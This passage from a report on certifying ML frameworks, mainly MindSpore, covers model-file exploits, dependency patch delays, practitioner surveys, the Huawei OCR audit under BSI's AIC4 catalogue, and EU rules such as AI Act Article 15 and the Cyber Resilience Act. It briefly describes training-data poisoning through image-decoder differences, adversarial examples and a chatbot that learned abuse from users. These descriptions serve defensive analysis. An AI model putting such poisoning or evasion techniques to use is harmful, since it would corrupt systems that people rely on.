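Blocking instructions when a model loads doesn't stop every attack through a model file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) identifies eight recorded flaws in Keras and PyTorch that an attacker could exploit through a model. The seven Keras flaws take effect when a program loads the model, but the PyTorch flaw takes effect later, when the model computes an answer.

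None of this proves that such attacks are frequent. Docker Scout gives Zhou's flaw an exploit prediction score of 0.00225, an estimated chance of about 0.2% that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Application developers can reduce the risk by loading models in a sandbox and only from known sources.

MindSpore has its own loading code, so these flaws do not affect it. But its evaluation did not cover running models in ordinary use, so a comparable flaw in MindSpore would not contradict the certificate.

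### How long fixes take to arrive

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how long flaws take to fix. It covers 890 flaws in the packages used by the code published with 52 open-source large language models. Denial of service was the most common type, with 262 cases. The results are more informative about TensorFlow than about other frameworks, because TensorFlow and two general-purpose packages, Django and Ansible, accounted for 71% of the flaws.

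Liu and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before public disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, in a median of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%. For software in general, *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed the search for software flaws, reports a median time from report to fix of between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Its sample was 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to vendors. The comparison does not show that AI packages get faster fixes, because Liu and colleagues counted from public disclosure, while the *SoK* figure is counted from the private report.

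A delay of 25 days can still be too long. *SoK* also examined flaws that appeared on a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their public record, and found a median gap of two to five days between the record and the listing. Most flaws never reach such a list, but those that do may reach it before a fix exists.

Flaws take much longer to discover than to repair. Liu and colleagues found a median of 56.2 months between the first affected version and public disclosure, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A Common Criteria certificate is valid for 60 months. If MindSpore resembles the packages Liu and colleagues studied, about half of the flaws that are introduced in the certified version and eventually disclosed would be disclosed only in the last few months of the certificate's validity or after it expires. The certificate obliges Huawei to track and correct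 reported flaws, but Huawei cannot correct flaws that nobody has found.

Users then have to install the fixes. Liu and colleagues found that 25 of 33 language-model projects that specified package versions allowed at least one vulnerable version. This somewhat overstates the danger, because it counts any range that included a vulnerable version, even if a new user would normally get a safe one. But 19.8% of the entries that specified one exact version named a vulnerable one, which a user following them would install.

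Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Many of the others may be research code that nobody maintains, so they are weak evidence about companies with products to support. Still, other developers may build on that code.

A securely configured computer can become insecure while its owner browses the web, as a recent attack on Ray shows. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work over several computers. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), a developer running an affected version could lose control of the machine by visiting a malicious website or loading a compromised advertisement, because the page could reach the Ray service on that machine and run commands there.

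Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, but attackers were still exploiting it in August 2026, nine months after its disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. If an attacker got into a MindSpore developer's computer this way, the assumption that no attacker can reach the stored data would no longer hold, even though nobody had attacked MindSpore itself.

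### Trustworthy training data

It is harder to find out how often training data is trustworthy, because ordinary tests may not detect successful poisoning. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some frameworks decoded images differently from common desktop viewers. An attacker could exploit the difference by making a file that looks harmless in a viewer but gives the model a different picture, so a developer could check every image in the training set and still miss the problem.

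In *AI Product Security*, a developer guide from the telecommunications company Ericsson, Isaac and Reno (2023) consider the risk greater when data comes from the public or from many separate participants. They recommend verifying contributors, watching for unusual changes in class proportions, and drawing random samples from a large pool. They warn that none of these measures is a complete solution and that a change in the data may be natural.

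The assumption that nobody retrains the model while it is in service does not always hold. In a well-known case, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours it was repeating abuse that users had sent it.

### What practitioners know

Huawei considered its assurance level suitable for "a security-aware application developer". Several studies have surveyed practitioners about their knowledge of attacks on machine learning, though not specifically about MindSpore.

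In 2020, Kumar and others interviewed 28 organisations about how they secured their machine-learning systems and found that 25 lacked the right tools. The interviews also showed that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to protect such systems, according to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Boenisch and others reached a similar conclusion from 72 participants, who tended to put functionality before security.

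Bieringer and others (2022) studied how practitioners in small companies think about attacks on machine learning models. Some considered these attacks important, while others did not know about them or were not worried. Many confused them with ordinary computer security threats, and "the boundaries between the corresponding threats were often unclear". Someone who confuses the two might encrypt the model file, restrict access to the server and believe the model is protected against adversarial examples.

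Mink and others (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies rarely use defences. A main obstacle was that practitioners had little contact with the attacks or the tools. Grosse and others (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that people who knew something about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who did not.

Kakkad and colleagues did the newest survey, asking 12 professionals in security or machine learning about their background, the models they had worked with, and the attacks they considered possible. Eight had experience with neural networks, and seven of these had used convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Only four of the eight saw possible security problems in convolutional networks.

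When the eight chose the description that best fitted an attack on a neural network, five picked poisoned training data, two picked altered inputs (evasion attacks) and one picked reverse engineering of the model. Altered inputs are the only threat in MindSpore's security target. The answers suggest that practitioners may worry most about poisoning, which Huawei excluded by assumption. The other six may still have known about evasion attacks, since each person could pick only one description.

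About two thirds of the 12 participants also thought that security measures could affect a model's accuracy. Huawei's own results for ResNet50 show that adversarial training does, so a developer could know about this defence and have good reason not to use it.

In this survey, education in security correlated significantly with concern about attacks (p = 0.035), but education in machine learning did not (p = 0.056). The contrast is weak because the survey had so few participants that a single different answer could have put both p-values on the same side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

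Isaac and Reno sensibly tell developers to ask where in the pipeline someone could alter an input and whether the path from the camera to the model is secure. Their guide also recommends defensive distillation, but that advice was out of date because Pintor and colleagues had shown two years earlier that this defence fails against a correctly working attack.

### How common the security-aware developer is

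These studies are small, but the sample of 28 organisations is unlikely to have missed a well-equipped majority by chance alone. If at most three had the right tools, the share was at most about 11%. Three out of 28 in a random sample would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 28%.

The more serious problem is that the samples were not random. Kakkad and colleagues recruited participants through posters at a cybersecurity conference and a message board for their university's alumni, then chose 12 of the 24 people who replied. These volunteers probably know more about security than the average developer, which would make security practices look better than they are. But companies with strong defences may refuse to discuss them, which would have the opposite effect. Most of the interviews are also several years old, and newer tools and training may have improved security since then.

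The studies also measured awareness more than competence. Their published findings do not show how many participants had the practical skills MindArmour users need, such as telling a weak attack from a strong one. Someone can worry about adversarial examples and still trust the Carlini-Wagner result in Huawei's table.

On this evidence, developers of the kind Huawei assumed are probably a minority, perhaps no more than a quarter of those who build applications with machine learning. People who look for a certified framework may be more careful than other developers, but no survey has covered them.

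## Audits of AI services and the rules that call for them

Many people who depend on a model use it only through a company's service, so an audit of that service is more useful to them than a certificate for the framework behind it. In December 2021, four months before MindSpore received its first Common Criteria certificate, an independent auditor examined Huawei Cloud's optical character recognition (OCR) service, which converts images of text into editable text. Huawei's engineers tested the service with MindArmour.

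### What the AIC4 catalogue asks

The audit followed the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (AIC4) from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The catalogue, dated 2 February 2021, sets "a baseline level of security" for independent auditors to assess. It extends an older catalogue, C5, which covers the general security of cloud services. The audit firm KPMG treats a valid C5 attestation as a precondition for AIC4, while BSI would in principle accept a comparable catalogue. Huawei Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about C5* reports a 2020 assessment with "zero deviations".

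BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* requires providers to include AI-specific attacks in their risk management, analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness, and adopt safeguards. The audit report should explain to customers what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are. BSI's description does not specify attacks that every provider must run or an accuracy that every service must reach, because BSI considers it an open question how far the robustness of neural networks can be audited.

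As described, the criteria would allow a provider with a fragile model to meet them by taking reasonable safeguards and honestly reporting the remaining weakness. This design is defensible, but it works only if customers read the report. BSI does not choose the auditors or see their reports. It advises customers to request a report regularly, for example every year, and to judge for themselves whether the service suits their application.

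### The text-recognition audit

MindSpore's project site describes the audit in an undated English article and a Chinese one dated 19 May 2022 (MindSpore, 2022). The Chinese article adds that the service met 100% of its security objectives. It also says that Huawei had advised BSI on the catalogue, drawing on a pilot project. Neither article names the auditor.

Huawei's engineers found that the models behind most OCR services performed poorly under natural disturbances and adversarial examples. The only example they give is the text-box detector, which locates the words before another part of the system reads them. Its accuracy under attack was "just 66%" according to MindSpore's English article, and below 66% according to the Chinese one.

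The English article lists the attacks as "noise check, PGD, and PSO". Huawei's security target includes PGD and particle swarm (PSO), but no attack called noise check. In Chinese, the words for "check" and "salt and pepper" sound alike, and MindArmour has a salt-and-pepper attack. Most likely, someone mistyped "salt and pepper" as "check" in Chinese, and a translator rendered the error literally.

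The engineers responded by adding a detector for adversarial examples and training on augmented data. The English article reports "over 95% accuracy to identify adversarial examples". The Chinese word, *shibie*, can mean identify or recognise, so the original could also mean that the model correctly recognised over 95% of the altered images.

The two readings describe very different services. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered images. On one reading, the detector stops 950 and the model gets 66% of the other 50 right, so the service gives 33 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and refuses the rest. On the other reading, it gives 950 right answers.

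A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which Huawei does not give. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, 100,000 uploads contain 100 adversarial images, and the detector catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary images, it raises 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the images it flags are adversarial. Huawei also does not say whether the attacks were designed to evade the detector, although researchers had by then bypassed many published detectors.

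*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires an auditable robustness claim to state the thing assessed, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and a criterion for acceptance. Huawei's account names a type of model and three attacks, but omits the number of images, the perturbation budget, the definition of accuracy, the version of MindArmour and the score that would have counted as a failure. It is also unclear whether the 66% refers to Huawei's own model, since the sentence before it is about most OCR services.

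The auditor's report may contain all of this. AIC4 audits are modelled on C5 audits, which come in two types. In one, the auditor judges whether a provider's measures are suitably designed at a given date, and in the other, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months. It is not clear from the public account which type Huawei had.

Outsiders can at least try the method. The MindSpore MindArmour 1.7 documentation lists a tutorial on testing the robustness of CNN-CTC, an OCR network that reads text. The 66% figure, however, is for a network that locates text.

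Huawei obtained an audit report, which a customer would have to request. MindSpore's Chinese headline calls the result a security certification of the highest international level, but BSI describes its criteria as minimum requirements and states that no procedure exists for certifying that a provider meets them.

T Cloud Public, part of Deutsche Telekom, also reports an audit of Telekom's AI products against the AIC4 catalogue. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues, and has since written catalogues for particular sectors. The finance catalogue turns the EU AI Act's requirements into a testing framework for banks, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*.

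### Certificates for an organisation

A buyer may also see certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The auditor checks that the organisation has these in place and follows them.

IBM has such a certificate for the management system behind Granite, its family of open-source language models. In *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist write that IBM was the first major developer of open-source models to obtain one, and that the audit found "zero major non-conformities". In such audits, a major non-conformity is a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether the management system works, so the audit may still have found minor ones.

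The certificate includes no robust accuracy for any Granite model, because the standard does not require one. An auditor might well ask whether IBM tests its models against attacks and what it does with the results. But an organisation could pass with a model that failed under the first serious attack, provided it had assessed that risk, decided how to treat it and kept the records.

Auditing the organisation has one advantage over certifying a product, because a management system carries over from one release to the next while a product certificate covers a single version. If the system makes a team test every model, it is useful, but how useful depends on the tests, which the buyer still has to ask about.

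IBM has turned some of the practices it uses for Granite into a public checklist for open-source AI projects, called the AI Baseline. It covers tools as well as models, so framework maintainers could follow it. The requirements depend on a project's maturity and risk. The checklist extends the baseline for open-source projects published by OpenSSF, an industry group, and IBM has said it may offer the checklist to that group.

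### Article 15 of the AI Act

All the evidence so far is voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require evidence of robustness for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

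Researchers call resistance to adversarial examples robustness, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats adversarial examples under cybersecurity. In the article, robustness mainly concerns errors, faults and systems that learn from their own output. Finck (2025) interprets both terms as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance, and identifies shortcomings in the provisions. The distinction matters in practice because some of the Act's shortcuts to compliance cover only cybersecurity.

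The provider of the AI system has this duty. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, which in this report's terms is usually the application developer. Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million.

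The Act mostly does not bind framework providers. Article 25 requires suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs. It exempts anyone who publishes such tools, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A recital encourages these suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards. An application developer who uses MindSpore or PyTorch therefore has no right under the Act to the missing test settings, even though Article 15 might give the developer a reason to want them.

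Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. An amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

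The AI Act leaves cars to their own approval law, so Article 15 does not directly bind a carmaker that uses the traffic-sign classifier. The Commission must still take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that law. The same network might fall under Article 15 if someone sold it as a safety component for managing road traffic.

### What counts as appropriate

A developer cannot determine by testing whether 44% or 74% robust accuracy is "appropriate". The Act relies on harmonised standards to define this more precisely. If a system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper, calls for context-sensitive standards on robustness.

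iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard for the cybersecurity part, lists the same attacks as Article 15, including adversarial examples, and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. Developers lack such criteria. The criteria will be hard to write because a fixed list of attacks quickly goes out of date, and a general instruction to test thoroughly did not stop researchers from publishing defences that others soon broke.

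The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the assessment of neural network robustness. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview, and part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods of proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. It defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

The word "specified" makes the definition useful. Most of Huawei's attack results have no perturbation budget, so nobody could restate them as claims about stability. An assessor also needs to know a classifier's accuracy, because one that answers "stop sign" to every picture is perfectly stable. The series gives assessors methods, but whoever sets the requirement decides the pass mark.

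ETSI, another European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It groups 13 principles into five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. Developers and system operators must secure their software supply chains and design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Developers must also test systems before release. The standard defines a developer as an organisation that creates or adapts a model or system, so a company that publishes only a framework is part of someone else's supply chain. Conforming to EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

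National bodies are also producing guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a cybersecurity guideline with a chapter on adversarial attacks and a robustness guideline with a self-assessment questionnaire. In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI, including predictive models that an organisation uses or fine-tunes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

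The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating the framework itself, because it covers software as such. It applies to hardware and software placed on the EU market but not to web services (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). An OCR program that customers install would normally be covered, while a service used only through a website would not. The Act also excludes cars that fall under vehicle-approval law.

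Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, even for products already on the market. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
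| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other measure is available | One month |

These deadlines suit a faulty image decoder, but whether they also apply to adversarial examples is debatable. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a classifier's susceptibility to altered images arguably fits. If so, a manufacturer with reliable evidence that someone had fooled its product this way would have to send a warning within a day. The deadline for the final report would be harder to apply, since it runs from the date of a corrective measure and retraining might only reduce the problem. The framework maintainers' policies would be little help in deciding whether adversarial examples count, since most do not mention them.

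The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess their products' risks, deliver them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally support them for at least five years. They must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, and report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it.

The Act creates the role of open-source software steward for legal persons, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation appears to be one. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, but they do not face fines. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) covers what the first deadline means for stewards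 and maintainers.

It is less clear whether Huawei counts as a manufacturer under the Act. According to Fermigier, the final text and the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 exempt individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises. Huawei gives MindSpore away, but it also sells processors and cloud services that run it, and one of the Act's recitals treats offering a software platform to monetise other services as a sign of commercial activity. If Huawei is a manufacturer, its practice of maintaining a stable branch for six to twelve months might not satisfy a five-year support period. The Act would, however, allow it to fix only the latest version of MindSpore, which has no certificate, if users could move to that version free of charge and without paying for changes to their systems.

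The Act also provides for voluntary attestations of the security of open-source software to help manufacturers with their due diligence. A framework's maintainers, or a company that depends on it, could obtain evidence that many manufacturers could reuse. Fermigier reports that, as of September 2026, neither an attestation mechanism nor any harmonised standard under the Act existed.

### EUCC, the European successor

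EUCC, a common EU scheme that also uses the Common Criteria, has replaced the Dutch scheme that certified MindSpore. The Commission adopted EUCC in January 2024, and it began to apply in February 2025. MindSpore 1.9 received its certificate between those dates.

EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the vulnerability analysis assumes. The analysis in EAL2 corresponds to "substantial" and the analysis in EAL4 corresponds to "high". The holder of an EUCC certificate must monitor the product for vulnerabilities, analyse their effect and tell the certification body about those that matter. The certification body can withdraw the certificate. Under the Dutch certificate, by contrast, Brown left customers to decide when they needed a re-assessment.

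Moving to EUCC would not by itself improve the robustness requirements. Whoever writes a security target would still choose the attacks and pass marks, so Huawei could submit the same eleven attacks with the same generous pass marks and be certified at level "high".

### Several defences instead of one

Article 15 refers to measures in the plural for a technical reason. Berghoff and colleagues argued in 2020 that no single defence can give an AI application even a minimum level of security. They reasoned that attackers will eventually learn how a defence works, so designers should assume it is public, as cryptographers do. They also noted that no general defence had yet held up against attackers who adapted to it.

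A second part of the argument is that an attacker can target any link in the supply chain, from the training data to the camera, and will tend to pick the easiest. Adversarial training makes one link harder to attack but does not protect the others.

The proposed remedy combines different kinds of measures. Laws deter some attackers. Background checks and human supervision stop others, as when a border guard notices a traveller wearing strange glasses that would fool the face-recognition system. Signatures and detailed training records make tampering easier to trace. Defences inside the model are a last resort against attacks that the other measures fail to stop.

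Adding layers of defense helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Suppose a car uses two classifiers and raises an alarm when they disagree, and an attacker can fool each of them on 30% of images. Both would fail on 9% of images if the failures were independent, but on 30% if every image that fooled the first also fooled the second in the same way. Berghoff and colleagues recommend models that differ in design and training data, but expect only a modest benefit.

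Defences have improved since 2020, but even the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of images under the standard test. That error rate is still a strong reason for a braking system to have other safeguards.

Berghoff and colleagues also doubted that anyone would ever certify that an arbitrary AI system works correctly. They suggested something more like a driving test, which enforces a certain standard without guaranteeing that a driver will obey every rule. A result would apply only to the version of the model tested, so a system that keeps learning would need repeated testing.

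### The framework certificate as evidence

A developer who has built a product with MindSpore 1.9 might reasonably want to include the framework's certificate in the compliance file. Its value as evidence depends on who has to prove what.

| Rule | What the framework's provider must do | What the application developer must do | Use of the MindSpore 1.9 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (voluntary) | Nothing | As a cloud provider, analyse attacks, adopt safeguards and disclose limits | Background on the testing tool |
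| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing, if the framework is open source | As provider of a high-risk system, achieve and document an appropriate level | Minor supporting evidence |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Light duties as a steward, full duties as a manufacturer | As manufacturer, secure the product and check its components | Weak evidence of due diligence |
| EUCC (voluntary) | As applicant, pass an evaluation and monitor vulnerabilities | Nothing, unless certifying its own product | None directly; Huawei could reuse some of the material |
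| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Nothing, unless it also releases models | Design for attacks, test, and secure the supply chain | Some evidence about a supplier |

The AI Act comes closest to accepting such a certificate. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its certificate from a recognised European scheme covers them. MindSpore's certificate does not qualify because it comes from a national scheme and covers a library rather than the high-risk system. A new EUCC certificate for MindSpore would solve only the first problem. To solve the second, the system's developer would need to have the finished product evaluated against a security target written for that product.

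The certificate can still support a narrower claim. A developer who hardened a classifier with MindArmour has to show that the tool worked, and can cite the certificate as evidence that a laboratory repeated Huawei's tests on that exact version of the tool. This evidence can legitimately go in the technical file, but the file also needs test results for the classifier itself.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer needs evidence about a component such as MindSpore, so the certificate should be most useful here. However, the checks suggested in the Act's recitals include whether a component receives regular security updates and whether it is free of publicly registered vulnerabilities, and the certificate covers MindSpore 1.9, which is long past its maintenance period. A developer who chose a current, uncertified version with regular updates would probably have an easier case to make.

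Owotogbe and colleagues found that practitioners want audits to cover this kind of dependency. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to one addition, on external components and the supply chain. The survey measured opinion, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. But the addition suggests that a framework certificate belongs in the part of an audit that deals with suppliers, alongside separate evidence about the model.
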